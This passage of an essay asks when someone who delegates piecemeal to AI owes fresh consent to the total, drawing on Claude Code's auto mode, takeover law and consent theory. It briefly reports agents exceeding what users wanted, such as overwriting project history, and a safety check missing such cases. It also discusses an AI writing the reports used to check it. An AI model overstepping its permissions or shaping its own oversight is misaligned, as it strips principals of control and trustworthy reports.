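Anthropic mostly stopped asking users for approvals after finding that they meant little. From 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans started in auto mode, in which an automated check reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. People who had fixed another setting kept it, and some who had chosen a different default were asked once whether to switch. Everyone else on those plans received a notice and moved to auto mode unless they changed the setting back. On 22 October, the company announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps the following week.

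The change may well be good for users. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June that its safety system had flagged. It found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. An AI model did the grading, and users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. But even if the change made users safer, that doesn't show they consented to it. For those who never touched the setting, the case for consent rests on their not having switched back, and it is stronger because switching takes only one keyboard shortcut.

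The automated check also has to judge what users have consented to, and its mistakes can resemble the vendor's argument. In tests described in Anthropic's earlier post, the check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses the company examined, the check correctly classed the action as dangerous but treated something the user had said or approved earlier as permission for it. For example, a user had asked the agent to clean up a set of proposed changes, and the check took this to cover overwriting the project's history. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action before. Anthropic rightly notes that "one approval isn't a pattern", but a long run of approvals may be no better evidence of consent if the user wasn't reading the requests.

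### A total that somebody measures

Anthropic also publishes an index of how much of its own AI research and development its model Claude "leads". Pistillo and colleagues cite its rise from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Campbell's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (2026) also reported the 26%, and EconoTimes' *Claude Rated "Lead" for 26% of Anthropic R&D Work; None Fully Autonomous* (2026) still gave that figure in mid-October. People still supervise the work that Claude leads, and Anthropic's own models made the ratings.

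Other measures are consistent with this. According to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, AI agents at Anthropic began working more hours than people in March 2026. In November, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published a review based on the company's internal data and interviews with its staff. The review found that researchers used the models mainly as assistants, not replacements, according to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*, so the word "leads" may overstate the models' role. Anthropic blacked out most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. The company has promised its own analysis within weeks, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), so a newer figure may follow.

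The director had no such measure of her own total, and most organisations probably don't either. But the index doesn't show whether anyone at Anthropic decided on the total. The percentage would be the same whether the company's leaders set out to reach 26% and approved it or hundreds of researchers each handed over one more task because the last one had gone well. The pressure to hand over more continues either way. Business Today reports that agents at the company spend about 80% of their session time waiting for people's instructions, decisions or approvals.

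## When a fresh, explicit consent is owed

An index like Anthropic's can show how much an AI has taken over, but not when somebody should ask the principal to consent to the total. The director's vendor never asked her. He didn't need to after the second handover, when the AI had only two small tasks and she knew about both. But if nobody may take over the running of her firm without her permission, he should have asked her at some point before the AI was running it.

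In other fields where small steps add up to something large, lawmakers have had to decide when to require fresh consent. Some of their rules depend on the amount, some on whether the facts have changed, and some on whether the next step gives a new kind of power.

### When small amounts add up

One shareholder can gain control of a listed company without making a large purchase. Britain's Takeover Code addresses this in Rule 9, which has statutory force according to Slaughter and May's *A Guide to Takeovers in the United Kingdom* (2026). Anyone whose shares reach 30% of the votes must offer to buy out all the other shareholders, in cash, at no less than the highest price they have paid in the past year. The rule applies whether they reached 30% "by a series of transactions over a period of time or not", as quoted in Corporate Law and Governance's *UK* (2008). Someone who buys 1% a month must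 therefore make the offer in the thirtieth month, even though that purchase is no larger than the first.

The rule also counts the shares of anyone acting in concert with him, so four friends can't take 10% each and claim to be under the threshold. A principal who uses four AI systems from four vendors might need a similar rule if the systems share data and work as one.

Between 30% and 50%, any further purchase triggers the duty again. Wedlake Bell's *Navigating the Takeover Code* confirms that these limits still apply in 2026. That year the Takeover Panel, which writes the Code, consulted on amendments that Baker McKenzie's *United Kingdom Takeover Panel consultation miscellaneous Code amendments* (2026) describes as "generally minor and technical". According to Reed Smith's *UK Takeover Panel consultation*, they would simplify the notes to Rule 9 without changing the thresholds.

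Rule 9 protects the other shareholders by letting them sell at a fair price, even if they can't stop the change of control. It doesn't require their consent. The vote that can replace the offer is a closer model of fresh consent. If a company wants to issue new shares that would take somebody past 30%, the Panel will normally waive the offer when the independent shareholders have voted for the issue. They then know they are approving that person's control, not just another sale of shares.

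Investors can also learn of the total in advance. The Takeover Panel's *Instrument 2025 1* (2025) allows a dispensation from the offer when a company joining the stock market discloses that someone may later cross the threshold. This might happen because that person holds share options, or because other shares lose their extra votes on a set date. In the second case, the person's share of the votes rises even though they buy nothing. The AI in the director's office gained control in a similar way when the purchasing clerk left.

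### When the facts change

US federal rules on research with human subjects base consent on what the participant knows. Under 45 CFR 46.116, researchers must give people certain information before they agree to take part. Where appropriate, researchers must also say that they will pass on significant new findings that may affect a participant's willingness to continue.

Strictly, this is a promise to inform, and the section doesn't require the participant to sign again. Ethics boards often ask for new consent anyway if the news is serious. Suppose a woman joins a trial of a drug with no known effect on the liver, and in the sixth month the researchers find that it damages the liver of one patient in fifty. Her original consent was valid, and the researchers have followed the plan she agreed to. But she agreed before anyone knew about the damage, so her signature is poor evidence that she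 would accept the risk.

Unlike Rule 9, this trigger doesn't depend on anyone taking a further step. In the director's office, a software upgrade, a staff member leaving, or the discovery that the AI has been overpaying a supplier might prompt a fresh question.

This depends on someone tracking the findings as they accumulate. The same federal rules require researchers, where appropriate, to monitor the data, and large trials often give that job to a separate committee. Without monitoring, a series of findings, each too small to report, could add up to a significant one that nobody reported.

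### When the power is of a new kind

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court used a different test in June 2009, when it ruled on the Treaty of Lisbon, which reformed the European Union. The court let Germany ratify the treaty, but held that the German constitution forbids giving the EU the power to decide its own powers, which German lawyers call *Kompetenz-Kompetenz*. Germany can hand over many particular powers and still decide whether to hand over the next one, but if it handed over the power to take more, the EU would no longer need its approval.

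The court also objected to how little say the German parliament would have in later changes. The treaty let EU governments make some changes without a new treaty, such as replacing unanimous votes with majority votes. For some of these, national parliaments had six months to object. The court did not accept parliament's silence as agreement, and ruled that Germany's representative could approve such a change only if parliament had approved it first.

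Britain's European Union Act 2011 went further and required voters to agree in a referendum before the government could give up certain British vetoes or ratify treaty changes that gave the EU new powers. Some changes were exempt if they would not affect Britain significantly. Parliament repealed the Act in 2018 as part of leaving the EU, and no referendum took place under it.

Each of those referendums would have been about the next transfer. Voters who approved five transfers over twenty years would, like the director, never have decided on the whole. The 2016 referendum, which Parliament set up under a separate law, did cover the whole, since voters chose between remaining in the EU and leaving it. The 2011 Act is therefore a model for when to ask for consent, but the questions it required would have been too narrow.

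### Where the triggers fall in the director's record

Shares have an obvious total from which to calculate 30%, but office tasks don't. Counting handovers, the AI reaches 30% at the twelfth of forty, but nobody knew in advance that there would be forty. If the office makes 60 kinds of routine decision, the AI reaches 30% of those at the eighteenth handover. If the firm measures by money, the AI probably reaches 30% at the seventeenth, because whoever chooses the suppliers directs most of the spending. On all three measures, the vendor would have asked for fresh consent in the first year, while she could still take everything back in about two weeks.

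The first material change also comes with the seventeenth handover, when the system that pays suppliers starts choosing them. The next comes when the clerk leaves after the twenty-sixth.

Telling her about that afterwards would have been useless because she could no longer go back, so the vendor had to ask while she still could. He couldn't have known that the clerk would resign, but he could have seen that the clerk had placed no orders for months. A cautious rule would be to ask when going back would take half as long as the firm could survive, which for her is three weeks. She passed that point between the seventeenth and twenty-fifth handovers.

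The fortieth handover is a change in kind. The AI still can't extend its own remit, because the director approves every addition. But if the vendor proposes a forty-first task, she will judge the proposal by reports that the AI wrote about its own work. A handover could also give the AI the power that worried the German court. For example, if the forty-first page let it take over any task after watching the staff do it fifty times, the director might never be asked to approve another task.

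This trigger doesn't depend on how much the AI already does. If the reports had been the fourth handover, the vendor would have had to ask for her consent then, even though the AI was doing only three other tasks.

| Trigger | Where it falls | What sets it off | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accumulated amount | Between the 12th and 18th handovers, depending on the measure | The AI has 30% of the tasks or the spending | A few tasks that are dangerous together |
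| Material change | The 17th, and again before the 26th | One system chooses and pays; going back would take three weeks | A slow change that nobody measures |
| Change in kind | The 40th, and any handover that lets the AI extend its remit | The AI writes the reports used to check it | A large total of ordinary tasks |

The amount trigger and the first material change come close enough together that one question can cover both. A vendor who respected all three triggers would have asked about the total three times in two years, at the seventeenth handover and before the twenty-fifth and fortieth.

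A change in kind is the strongest reason to ask for fresh consent, because it leaves the principal with less control over every later step. The total amount handed over is the weakest reason, since nothing special happens at 30%, but it is the easiest trigger to apply and works even when nobody has noticed a dangerous combination.

Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intent*, propose a similar check for AI agents. They call the set of actions that an agent may take without asking its delegation envelope. For a sequence of actions $a_1, \dots, a_k$, it isn't enough that each one lies inside its own envelope $D_j$. The sequence as a whole must also pass a test $G$:

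$$a_1 \in D_1 \wedge \dots \wedge a_k \in D_k \wedge G(a_1, \dots, a_k)$$

The test covers things like cumulative risk and the accountants' rule about separating duties. The director's forty approvals cover everything in the formula except $G$. Nobody in her office had written such a test, and the three triggers are a rough substitute for one.

### What the question must contain

The forty approvals do not amount to $C(T_{40};\,T_0)$, the director's consent to the total handover rather than no handover. A request for fresh consent must therefore describe both options and leave her free to choose either.

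The research rules are a useful guide to describing the total. They require researchers to begin with the key information, and they don't allow a consent form that merely provides "lists of isolated facts", which is what the director's forty pages would be if they were stapled together. She needs to know what the tasks add up to, and the vendor can explain this by describing what she would still be able to do. For example, could she find out that a supplier was overcharging her without relying on the AI? If she cancelled, who could do the work, and how long would it take them?

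The alternative needs a description too. The first draft of the 2016 referendum question was a yes-or-no question about whether Britain should remain in the EU. The Electoral Commission, which tests such questions, advised naming both options, and the final ballot paper did. But voters still had no agreed account of what leaving would involve, and Parliament argued about it for years. The director should likewise learn who would do the AI's work if she took it all back, and roughly what that would cost.

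She should also have the option of keeping part of the total. If she can choose only between everything and nothing, she may accept everything because she can't face doing the rota by hand again. A good middle option is the total without whatever set off the trigger. At the seventeenth handover, the vendor might have written:

> If you approve this, one system will choose your suppliers and also pay them. Your staff would need about two weeks to take back everything it does. Would you like it to do both, choose suppliers while your bookkeeper pays them, or hand back all its tasks?

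She is free to refuse only if refusing leaves her no worse off than before the vendor asked, though he may still charge a fair price for the work the AI keeps doing. She also needs time to think, and the change must wait for her answer. If the AI took over the payments whenever she failed to reply within a week, the vendor would be relying on her silence again. Somebody other than the AI should write the question, or at least check it, because the question is about how much the AI may do.

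If she says yes, she has consented to $T_{17}$ but not to whatever comes later. The vendor can then go back to asking for ordinary approvals until the next trigger. Asking early also makes her answer better evidence of what she wants, because she hasn't yet arranged the whole office around the AI.

### Whether any line is arbitrary

The vendor may object that these points are arbitrary, and that he has no more reason to ask at 30% than at 29%. The Takeover Code supports this objection, since it defines control as 30% of the votes whether or not the holder has control in fact. Swiss law sets the threshold at a third.

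Theories of vagueness can explain why there is no natural exact line, but they don't give people a reason to respect one that somebody has drawn. Dougherty (2016) offers such a reason in *Moral Indeterminacy, Normative Powers and Convention*. He imagines a neighbourhood with no rule about noisy parties. Noise is clearly permissible at eight in the evening and clearly wrong at three in the morning, but a party that is noisy until half past eleven may not clearly be either. This is unpleasant for everyone, because the host doesn't know whether to feel guilty and the neighbours don't know whether to resent her.

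The residents can settle the matter by agreeing unanimously that parties may be noisy until midnight and no later. Midnight has no special moral importance, but by agreeing to it they give up their claims against noise before midnight and take on a duty to be quiet afterwards. The agreement binds them for the same reason that promises and permissions do.

The director and her vendor could likewise have agreed in the first month that he would ask about the total at every fifteenth handover, or whenever going back would take three weeks. If he then went past the fifteenth without asking, he couldn't defend himself by saying that fourteen or sixteen would have been just as good.

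They should choose the line early, before either of them knows which handovers will fall on which side. Dougherty notes that people distrust an arbitrary choice by someone who stands to gain from it, and that even the person choosing may doubt her own motives. A vendor who decides in month ten that the proper time to ask is month thirty will look self-interested.

Dougherty thinks people can give up their claims through a convention, without an explicit agreement. Suppose one resident ends her party at midnight, the next copies her, and the habit spreads. If the neighbours all come to accept midnight as the customary time, and everyone knows this, they have given up their claims just as if they had voted to. Grudging tolerance would not change anything morally. Vendors and their customers might similarly settle on a customary point at which to ask for fresh consent.

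But an unjust convention may not bind anyone, so a custom that vendors impose on customers who can't leave wouldn't count. A majority can't give up the claims of a minority that openly objects, unless the minority accepts majority decisions. People can also give up only their own claims. One of the forty handovers lets the AI screen job applicants, and the director and her vendor can't settle how the AI may treat those applicants by agreeing on a line between themselves.

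Dougherty's view also gives the vendor an argument. If a landowner knows for years that people are taking a short cut across her estate, and says nothing although she could easily object, they may gain a permanent right to use the path. The vendor might gain a right to the total in the same way. But Dougherty requires that objecting be easy, which limits any such right to what the AI was openly doing before the clerk left. The earlier argument from silence has the same limit. This gives both of them another reason to want an explicit question.

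### Whether asking again wears people out

People who face too many requests stop reading them, as the studies of permission prompts showed. In *The Consent Burden in Consumer and Digital Markets*, Corren (2023) argues that asking for consent also moves work from the firm to the person it asks, who has to find the relevant information, make the decision, and often bear the loss if it turns out badly. Too much regulation may keep some firms out of a market, while too heavy a burden of consent tends to draw people into arrangements that are bad for them. Corren argues that better disclosure does not reduce this burden.

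Corren thinks regulators should mostly replace such requests with firm rules about what companies may do. Such rules would suit some of the 780 pairs of tasks in the director's office. If hardly any owner would want one system to pay suppliers and also write the only report on those payments, vendors could choose not to offer that combination, and nobody would have to read a page about it.

But a rule for every firm can't settle whether this owner wants an AI to run most of her office. Some owners would gladly let it, and a vendor who decided for them either way would be taking a decision that belongs to them.

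People could also give one broad consent in place of many narrow ones. Solove (2024), in *Murky Consent*, gives the example of video rentals. American law used to require a customer's consent each time a company disclosed what she had watched. Netflix wanted to make sharing easier, and Congress changed the law so that one consent could cover every film for two years. A customer deciding about one film will probably think about that film, but if she agrees to share everything for two years, she may forget the ones she would rather keep private.

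Experts on AI agents haven't settled how often an agent should ask for consent. Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, report on a workshop where 30 specialists discussed the problem. They expect explicit consent for every decision to fail, as cookie banners have. One alternative is for the agent to learn what its user wants and ask only when it departs from the expected path. They write that where to set the threshold for asking "remains an open question".

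Asking only about the unexpected would have done little for the director. Each handover was predictable from the one before, so the agent would have had nothing to ask about as the total grew. Jenkins and colleagues themselves warn that people may give up a good deal of autonomy to AI agents too gradually to notice.

Three questions about the total in two years wouldn't tire anyone, especially compared with forty approvals. The vendor could ask less often overall. Armesto and Kolb point out that institutions already delegate by approving rules rather than every action. In their example, a travel agent may rebook a domestic flight without asking if the cabin stays the same and the fare rises by no more than a fixed amount, but must ask about anything beyond that. They also want stricter conditions for more serious actions. The director could have approved ten harmless tasks on one page and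 saved her attention for the questions that mattered.

### Whether anyone could understand the total

Another objection is that nobody could give informed consent to something as complicated as forty tasks and all their interactions. Solove makes this point about privacy, arguing that a full account of what companies do with personal data is too long to read and a short one is too vague to help. In 2018 the privacy policies of the twenty most popular apps averaged nearly 4,000 words.

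People can consent to an arrangement without understanding every part of it, so the objection does not defeat fresh consent. Shareholders can decide whether one person should control their company without reading every contract it has signed. Likewise, the director could decide whether she wanted an AI to run her office once she knew who could check it and how she could get the work back. These facts can be explained in a paragraph, and they matter more to her decision than the details of the rota.

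The director also needs to know that the vendor's description is true. Corren notes that users of a digital platform usually can't discover its risks because only the company has the information, whereas someone buying a secondhand car can compare prices herself. The vendor should therefore ask for the director's consent before the fortieth handover, while her bookkeeper can still check his description without relying on the AI's reports.

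Some totals may be too complicated to summarize honestly. Nobody may be able to say how several thousand AI agents in a large company affect one another, or how long it would take people to replace them. In that case nobody can consent to the total in any useful sense, even if the board signs off on it. The company would have to justify the arrangement in another way, or keep it small enough for someone to explain.

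### What nobody can grant

For some totals, even perfectly explicit consent might not be enough. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argues that we should normally let people make their own choices, even bad ones, out of respect for their liberty. But a man who sells himself into slavery gives up all his later choices in a single act, which defeats the purpose of letting him choose. Mill concludes that a principle of freedom can't require that "he should be free not to be free".

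Not everyone accepts this. Nozick thought a free system would let people sell themselves into slavery. Someone who joins a strict religious order for life also gives up many later choices. Few people would forbid this, though most would want her to be able to leave.

Mill's argument doesn't prevent the director from handing over her firm, because a firm is property and she could sell it and never have a say in it again. Mill thought that contracts about money were the main exception to the rule that people should be able to change their minds. His argument applies more naturally to a man who lets an AI choose his work, his friends and where he lives, with no way to take any of those choices back. He may delegate each choice, but if Mill is right, he can't validly give up for good the power to make any of them, whether at once or in forty stages.

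One body may lack the power to consent to the total handover even if another has it. In the Lisbon judgment, the court held that Germany's parliament could not merge the country into a European federal state, and that only the German people could decide to do so. Similarly, an office manager who is allowed to approve a new way of doing the rota can't hand over the firm on the owner's behalf, however clearly the vendor asks him to consent. And if a society gave up control to AI permanently, it would bind people not yet born, who have not given up any of their claims.

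In these cases the vendor or the government has to leave something out of the total, which would usually be permanence. If the man can take back his choices next year and still knows how to make them, he is delegating them, not enslaving himself.

### Weak consent and a weak licence

Many principals will never be properly asked about the total, and many who are asked will just click through. Solove proposes a middle course for such cases. He thinks most consent to the use of personal data is a fiction, but that banning the practices people supposedly agree to would leave them too little freedom. He would treat this "murky consent" as giving a company a weak licence to use the data, which courts and regulators could easily invalidate.

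Under such a licence, the company would have to ask for consent in a way that suits the risk. It couldn't go beyond what people reasonably expect, put its own interests before theirs, or expose them or society to unreasonable risk. People could also withdraw at any time. Solove limits the proposal to privacy, but it fits the total handover to AI quite well, since consent to that would also be a fiction. Perhaps the director's vendor may keep running everything she has handed over for now, as long as he acts in her interest and doesn't treat her separate approvals as consent to the total.

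Solove also objects to fresh consent itself, because explicit agreement makes companies bolder. They have a document to point to, while a company that knows its permission is doubtful has reason to be careful. A vendor might ask for consent to the total mainly to get a signature that protects him when something goes wrong.

Explicit consent may well be a fiction when people sign without understanding. A consumer who taps "I agree" to let an assistant manage everything on her phone has probably given murky consent at best, and the company should treat it that way. The director is better placed because she reads her pages, and the vendor can explain the total in one of them. If the vendor asks her properly, her answer is more than a fiction, and she can say no. Under a weak licence, the total keeps growing until she or a regulator objects.

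Solove wants the law to ensure that what people supposedly agree to is good for them. This may protect them better than clicking "agree" does, but benefiting people is no substitute for getting their consent. A loyal vendor could run the director's firm well for years, under constant supervision from regulators, without finding out whether she wanted him to.

A weak licence is still reasonable between one fresh consent and the next. The vendor can't be sure exactly when he must ask again, and a director who discovers an interaction in month twelve shouldn't have to treat everything since month ten as a wrong against her. But Solove relies on withdrawal as the backstop when the consent itself is doubtful, and by month sixteen the director could no longer withdraw. After that, even a weak licence let the vendor keep everything he had, so he needed an explicit answer from her while the clerk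 was still at his desk.
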